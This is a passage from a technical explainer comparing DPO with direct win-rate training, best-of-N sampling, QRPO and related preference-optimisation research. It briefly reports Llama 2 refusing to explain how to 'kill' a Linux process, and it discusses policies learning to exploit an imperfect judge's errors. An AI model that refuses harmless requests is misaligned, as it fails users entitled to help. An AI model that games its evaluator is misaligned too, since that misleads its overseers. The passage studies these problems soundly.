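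They also built preference pairs for news, using a larger model's summaries as the chosen responses and the dataset's own summaries as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised Llama's win rate on news to 78.5%, but supervised fine-tuning on the same model-written summaries raised it to 83.4%. Better data for the new task made more difference than the choice of loss, although the trained models' summaries became less varied.

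### Choosing among several samples

If a system uses best-of-N sampling, the policy with the highest ordinary win rate may not be the best one to deploy. For example, a steady model might produce answers that each beat 70% of the reference model's answers, while half of a varied model's answers beat 95% of them and the other half beat 25%. The table gives each model's win rate against the reference model when both use the same sampling method.

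| Model | One answer | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 24% | 99% |
| Varied | 60% | 76% | 70% |

When each model is sampled four times, the varied model almost always produces at least one excellent answer, while extra samples don't improve the steady model's best answer. The worst of the four answers matters for safety because an attacker can repeat a harmful request until the model complies. The KL penalty usually prevents a policy from doing well on every measure.

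Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, train the policy for the sampling method it will use. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that a given answer beats, and let F(u) be the probability that the policy's answer ranks at u or lower. When there are many possible answers and none dominates, the best-of-N win rate against the reference model's own best of N is

1 − N × ∫ F(u)ᴺ uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

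For N = 1 this is the policy's average u, so each improvement in rank counts equally. For larger N, improvements near the top count most. The formula depends only on ranks, so a reward transformation that works for one reference model and reward model should work for others.

The training method has three steps.

1. Calibration replaces each reward with an estimate of u. For every training prompt, the reference model writes 100 answers, and the calibrated reward of a new answer is the share of them that it beats, with ties counting as half. With 100 samples, there is at least a 95% chance that all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values.
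2. Transformation changes how much each improvement in u is worth. For the best of 4, the new reward is e^(10u), so raising u from 0.9 to 1 is worth about 55 times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. For the worst of 4, the new reward is −e^(−10u), which gives the most weight to avoiding the lowest-ranked answers.
3. PPO maximises the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty.

In theory, the ideal reward for an answer is the rate at which the system's win rate rises as that answer becomes more likely. That rate depends on the policy, so an exact solution would have to update the reward and the policy together, which isn't feasible for a language model. Balashankar and colleagues instead searched for good transformations in a simulation and found that these exponentials were almost as good as the best one.

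In tests on PaLM 2 models, with a larger reward model as the judge, the method raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and up to 8% on Reddit summaries, compared with the best existing method. On the harmlessness data, it raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5%. Calibration without a further transformation also improved the ordinary win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness at a given KL divergence.

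The comparison covered PPO with the original reward, IPO, and two methods that imitate best-of-N sampling, one of which was BoNBoN. It didn't include DPO, so we don't know how much DPO loses from this mismatch. The mismatch isn't specific to DPO, because PPO and IPO also train for a single answer. But DPO can't use the remedy directly, because a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't show how an answer ranks among the reference model's other answers.

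A system that can draw several samples per prompt may also need less training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that, under mild conditions on the reference and reward models, well-tuned best-of-N sampling from the reference model is optimal for win rate in both computation and use of data. A fair test of DPO for such a system would therefore give the starting model the same number of samples and the same reward model as the DPO-trained model.

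## Does training directly for win rate work better?

Training directly for win rate should work better in theory, because any improvement in the objective is then an improvement in win rate, which the DPO loss doesn't guarantee. In experiments by Zhang and Ranganath, however, models trained this way often fell well short of the predicted win rate, and some lost to the model they started from. Newer methods have done better, but comparisons with a well-tuned DPO are hard to find.

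### One judge for labels and evaluation

Zhang and Ranganath used Pythia-2.8B and two datasets: OpenAssistant, which ranks several answers to each prompt, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the model on all the answers, both chosen and rejected, to get a starting model.

They then trained another Pythia-2.8B to judge which of two answers to a prompt is better. It matched only 68.8% of held-out labels. They made its predictions more decisive by multiplying the log-odds by 5, which turns a 60% preference into 88%. This "oracle" both relabelled the training pairs and judged the trained models on 100 test prompts. Its preferences are correct by definition within the experiment, so a disappointing win rate can't come from a disagreement between labels and evaluation.

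They compared supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, DPO and a family of direct objectives. Each direct objective used PPO to maximise

average of h(P(policy's answer preferred to starting model's answer)) − β × KL

The function h either left the probability unchanged (the plain win rate) or took its logarithm or log-odds. The probabilities came from the oracle, from a learned judge trained on the oracle's labels, or from a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same labels. Using log-odds with the reward model is ordinary RLHF. The learned judges and reward models agreed with the oracle's labels 80% to 85% of the time. The three choices of h, three sources of probabilities, four values of β and two datasets gave 72 settings.

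### Expected and observed win rates

The best solution to each objective has a known form, so Zhang and Ranganath could calculate the win rate that perfect training would produce. For the direct objectives and DPO, a smaller β allows a higher win rate.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO with a large β matched their expected win rates. DPO with a small β fell short, and RLHF fell far short. Replacing RLHF's reward model with the oracle made the results worse, so errors in the reward model can't explain RLHF's shortfall. The DPO runs followed a configuration that keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. This may have hurt DPO at small β, where the win rate can peak early.

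The table gives win rates against the starting model for two of the four values of β.

| Objective | Judge in training | Anthropic, β = 0.001 | Anthropic, β = 0.1 | OpenAssistant, β = 0.001 | OpenAssistant, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Oracle | 65.3% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 66.2% |
| Win rate | Learned judge | 69.9% | 65.9% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Win rate | Reward model | 65.7% | 69.9% | 62.0% | 54.3% |
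| Log-odds | Oracle | 42.0% | 50.3% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Log-odds | Learned judge | 69.2% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 65.1% |
| Log-odds | Reward model (RLHF) | 70.5% | 69.4% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| Log probability | Oracle | 35.0% | 47.7% | 59.3% | 56.1% |
| Log probability | Learned judge | 38.4% | 63.9% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| Log probability | Reward model | 35.4% | 41.8% | 63.1% | 60.9% |

On the Anthropic data with β = 0.001, training on the log-odds objective with the oracle gave a win rate of 42.0%, while training on the plain win-rate objective with a learned judge gave 69.9%. This contradicts the theory. With so small a β, both objectives should lead to a policy that nearly always gives the best available answer, and the oracle should provide the better training signal because it also does the final judging.

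The full set of results shows the same pattern. In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model lost more comparisons than it won. The average win rate was 53.6% for training with the oracle, 58.0% with a learned judge and 57.6% with a reward model. A β of 0.1 gave the highest average on both datasets, although 0.001 has the better solution in theory.

The 69.9% figure may be unreliable, because three different settings on the Anthropic data have the same win rate (69.94%) and the same reported uncertainty. The three policies may have collapsed onto the same answers, or the table may contain a copying error.

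### Why the training loss predicted the win rate

Across the direct objectives, a lower training loss went with a higher win rate (p = 8.27 × 10⁻⁵). The choice of judge did not predict the win rate (p = 0.97), and neither did β (p = 0.13) or h (p between 0.54 and 0.87).

This makes sense if training often failed to get near the objective's theoretical optimum, because that optimum would then matter little. For a direct objective, the loss is the penalised win rate with its sign reversed, so a poor loss means that PPO made little progress.

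If the test covered all 72 settings, the p-value corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.45, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The p-values for h are high, but the objectives ranked differently on the two datasets. On the Anthropic data, the average win rate was 62% for the plain win-rate objective, 57% for log-odds and 46% for log probability. On OpenAssistant, log probability came first with 60%, and the other two had 56% to 57%. The effect of the objective may therefore depend on the data, but with one reported result per setting, this is hard to distinguish from chance.

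Another comparison shows more directly how much the optimiser matters. RLHF's objective leaves out the starting model's average reward, a constant that can't affect the best solution. Zhang and Ranganath put this term back, estimating it from one sampled answer at a time, which changed only the noise in the training signal. On the Anthropic data with β = 0.001, the win rate fell from 70.5% to 51.8%. On OpenAssistant with β = 0.1, it rose from 66.7% to 73.1%.

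Noise may also explain why log-odds worked so badly with the oracle. Sharpening turns a preference of 80% into 99.9%, which is a log-odds of 6.9, and more lopsided preferences produce even larger values. A few extreme comparisons can then dominate an update. The plain win rate stays between 0 and 1. With the oracle, training on it scored on average about 12 points higher than training on log-odds on the Anthropic data, and 11 points higher on OpenAssistant.

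Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF has the best theoretical properties, followed by DPO and then supervised fine-tuning, but that supervised fine-tuning is the easiest to optimise, followed by DPO and then RLHF.

Their experiment used one 2.8-billion-parameter model and one implementation of PPO, mostly with default settings and with a learning rate chosen on OpenAssistant. The result is enough to refute the idea that matching the objective to the metric guarantees a better model, but not to show that direct training is generally worse than DPO, because in the comparison by Xu and colleagues PPO did well only after considerable tuning.

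### The ceiling on supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers reliably reaches its target, but the target is low. Let g(y) be the average chance that answer y beats an answer from the starting model. If the starting model writes both answers in every pair, the best solution multiplies each answer's probability by 2g(y), because an answer enters the training data in proportion to how often it wins. The resulting win rate is

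average of 2g(y)² = 0.5 + 2 × variance of g(y)

where the average and variance are over the starting model's answers. The two sides are equal because g always averages 0.5.

In the three-answer example, g is 0.87 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.41 for c. Its variance is

0.1 × 0.37² + 0.5 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.09² ≈ 0.017

which gives a win rate of about 0.53. DPO's optimum at β = 1 has a win rate of 0.69. A starting model whose answers are all equally good has zero variance, so fine-tuning on its preferred answers can't improve it at all.

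Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate stays below 100% whenever the starting model has at least three possible answers. The formula implies a much lower limit. The average of g² is the chance that a random answer wins two comparisons, each against a different random answer. Among any three answers, at most one can beat both of the others, so this chance is at most one third. One round of supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers therefore has a target win rate of at most 66.7%, whatever the preferences are.

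Stricter filtering raises the limit. If k(y) is the chance that the filter keeps answer y, the win rate becomes

0.5 + covariance of k and g / average of k

A filter helps most when it keeps only the few answers that usually win. Keeping the best of four answers gives an 80% win rate under the ideal conditions that Gui and colleagues assumed, but it discards three quarters of the data. Generating more varied answers before labelling can also raise the limit, because it can increase the variance of g.

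### Surrogate losses

Engineers often train a model on one quantity and evaluate it on another. Users of a spam filter, for example, care about its error rate, the share of emails it misclassifies. But a tiny change to the filter's parameters usually leaves every classification unchanged, so the error rate has no useful gradient. Engineers therefore minimise log loss, the average negative log of the probability the filter gives to the correct label. Statisticians call such a stand-in a surrogate loss.

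Log loss and error rate can also disagree. The table compares two filters on the same ten emails.

| Probability given to the correct label | Log loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on all ten emails | 0.67 | 0% |
| 0.99 on nine emails, 0.40 on one | 0.10 | 10% |

Log loss remains a sensible choice because it is consistent, which means that if the filter could be any function, pushing the log loss towards its minimum would also push the error rate towards its minimum. Mohri and Zhong credit Bartlett and colleagues (2006) with the foundational account of which convex losses are consistent. Zhang and Ranganath link win-rate correspondence to a related question that Steinwart raised in 2007 when comparing loss functions.

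The classical guarantee covers less of the problem for DPO because the DPO loss and the win rate are averages over different sets of answers. A spam filter's log loss and error rate are averages over the same emails.

A better surrogate loss may still help. Mohri and Zhong tested a version of DPO that adds a minimum gap between scores, using UltraFeedback and a smaller preference dataset. They report that it consistently outperformed DPO and SimPO, with a head-to-head win rate of 58.5%. Their proofs concern ranking errors and don't explain the win rate, but the result suggests that a simple loss on fixed pairs can improve on DPO.

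### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the wider problem "objective mismatch", a term from model-based reinforcement learning. In that field, an agent learns to predict its environment and then plans with those predictions. A more accurate predictor doesn't always produce a better plan, because its accuracy may improve in situations that don't matter for the task.

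In RLHF, the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation can be mismatched. Engineers often assume that a rising reward means an improving model, although nobody has proved this. Lambert and Calandra blame this assumption for failures such as Llama 2's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. The reward model had scored cautious answers too highly, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to produce them.

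DPO removes one of the three connections by making the policy its own reward model. Lambert and Calandra point out that choosing the preference data and the evaluation remain problems, and that merging the two models makes each harder to study separately. They consider the connection between policy training and evaluation the smallest source of mismatch in RLHF, but it looks more serious for DPO, since the win rate can fall while the loss is still improving.

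Their paper is a position paper and doesn't test how much a better match would help. Zhang and Ranganath's results suggest that removing a mismatch isn't enough. When the oracle did both the training and the judging, there was no mismatch between the two, and the average win rate was lower.

### Best-of-N by reward and by win rate

The choice of metric can also change which method looks best. Huang and colleagues had shown that best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model is suboptimal in average true reward, and that a more complicated rule with a chi-squared penalty has a better guarantee. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N is optimal in win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if N is well chosen. The chi-squared rule can be arbitrarily worse in win rate than a simple alternative.

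The analyses also measure the reward model's quality differently. Huang and colleagues use the squared error of its scores, and Sriraman and Block use how often it picks the wrong winner from a pair of reference answers. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N returns.

To see why the two metrics disagree, suppose that 0.1% of the reference model's answers are disastrous, with a true reward of −100, but the reward model ranks them above all the others. The other answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly.

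| N | Chance of a disastrous answer | Win rate against the reference model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 90.0% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 93.9% | −2.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 89.6% | −8.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | −62.9 |

Best-of-30 has an excellent win rate because each disastrous answer counts as only one lost comparison, but its average reward is lower than that of returning the first answer. Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because preference data never reveal a true numerical reward, but average reward still matters wherever a single disaster does serious harm.

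The win rate also falls once N, the number of samples, is too large. Sriraman and Block bound the shortfall from a target policy by two terms. The first shrinks as N grows, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include an answer as good as the target's. The second is roughly N times the reward model's error rate, since each extra sample is another chance to draw an answer that the reward model overrates.

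One proposed way to stop the decline is to return a random answer from the top 1/M of the samples instead of the top-scoring one. In the example with M = 30 and N = 1,000, about 3% of the returned answers are disastrous and the win rate is about 95%, compared with 37% for ordinary best-of-1,000.

### Newer methods

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) provides the clearest comparison with DPO. Its method, QRPO, calibrates rewards much as Balashankar and colleagues did. It replaces an answer's reward with its quantile u, the answer's win rate against the reference model, measured with the reward model and counting ties as wins.

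Quantiles solve the problem that led DPO to use pairs. The sum Z(x) in DPO's derivation is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's answers. If the rewards are quantiles and ties are rare, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so

Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

With Z known, each answer has its own target and needs no partner:

target for log(π / π_ref) = u/β − log Z

With β = 0.1, the target makes the best answer about 10 times as likely as under the reference model and a middling answer about one fifteenth as likely. A policy that meets every target wins about 90% of comparisons with the reference model, if the reward model is right. The loss is the squared distance from these targets, so it rises when training pushes a good answer's probability below its target, a safeguard that DPO lacks. QRPO can train on a fixed set of answers, but someone must first sample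 and score several answers from the reference model for each prompt to estimate the quantiles.

Matrenok and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters using QRPO, DPO and two other methods, trying each method in more than 200 settings. They report that QRPO consistently had the best reward-model scores and AlpacaEval 2 results in chat. The average pass rates on LeetCode programming problems were as follows.

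| Method | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

QRPO's lead in programming is modest given the reported uncertainties of 1.4 points for DPO and 1.0 for QRPO. QRPO also uses each answer's score, while DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher. This extra information can't fully explain the lead, since REBEL uses the size of the difference between two rewards and did worse than DPO here. QRPO's result is still the best evidence in this group that a win-rate objective can beat a tuned DPO, partly because QRPO avoids the unstable PPO training that held back the direct objectives in the earlier experiment.

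Other methods use win rates as rewards in online reinforcement learning. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline that samples a group of answers to each prompt, compares every pair, and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward in GRPO. With 16 answers, this takes 120 comparisons per prompt. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer comparisons, bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO), which the earlier *Writing-Zero* introduced. BRPO picks one answer from the group at random and compares the others only with it, which takes 15 comparisons.

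Win rates within a group of answers always average 50%, unlike win rates against a fixed opponent, because every win for one answer is a loss for another. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that such rewards can't change the average reward GRPO is supposed to maximise, yet GRPO still updates the policy on them and slightly amplifies them. In effect, the policy trains against its current self. This can still improve the answers, but the reward curve stays flat, so a developer has to measure progress against a separate, fixed model.

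### When the judge is imperfect

Training on the evaluation metric is most attractive when the metric is right. With an imperfect judge, the policy may learn the judge's mistakes, and the risk grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Suppose a reward model picks the wrong winner in a share ε of comparisons between two answers from the reference model, and the policy makes no answer more than M times as likely as the reference model does. The proofs by Sriraman and Block imply that the policy's measured win rate can then exceed its true win rate by at most M × ε. With ε = 0.02, this limit is 10 points for M = 5, but it reaches 100 points for M = 50 and so no longer rules out any error.

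This bound applies to any training method, including DPO. But direct online training uses the judge to score each new kind of answer the policy produces and reinforces whatever scores well, so it is more likely than training on fixed pairs to favour answers the judge overrates. Zhang and Ranganath's experiment couldn't detect this problem because their oracle defined the right answer. In practice, the problem would add to the optimisation failures they observed.

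Training for win rate can also reduce exploitation of a judge, compared with maximising the same judge's raw scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested this on image generation. Maximising a reward model's scores made the images drift towards a dark style. Converting the same model's scores into win rates within each group of images substantially reduced the drift. An image that already beats the rest of its group gains nothing from a higher score, so training pushes less towards extreme scores, where the reward model may be least reliable. Whether the benefit is as large for language models remains to be tested.

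Direct training therefore makes the most sense when the judge is reliable on the policy's new answers and the optimiser is stable. A developer who lacks either can train with DPO and use the win rate only to choose a checkpoint, as Zhang and Ranganath recommend. Choosing among five checkpoints is far less likely to exploit the judge's errors than making thousands of updates based on its scores. For direct training, Zhang and Ranganath suggest running several random seeds, and the training loss can help identify failed runs.
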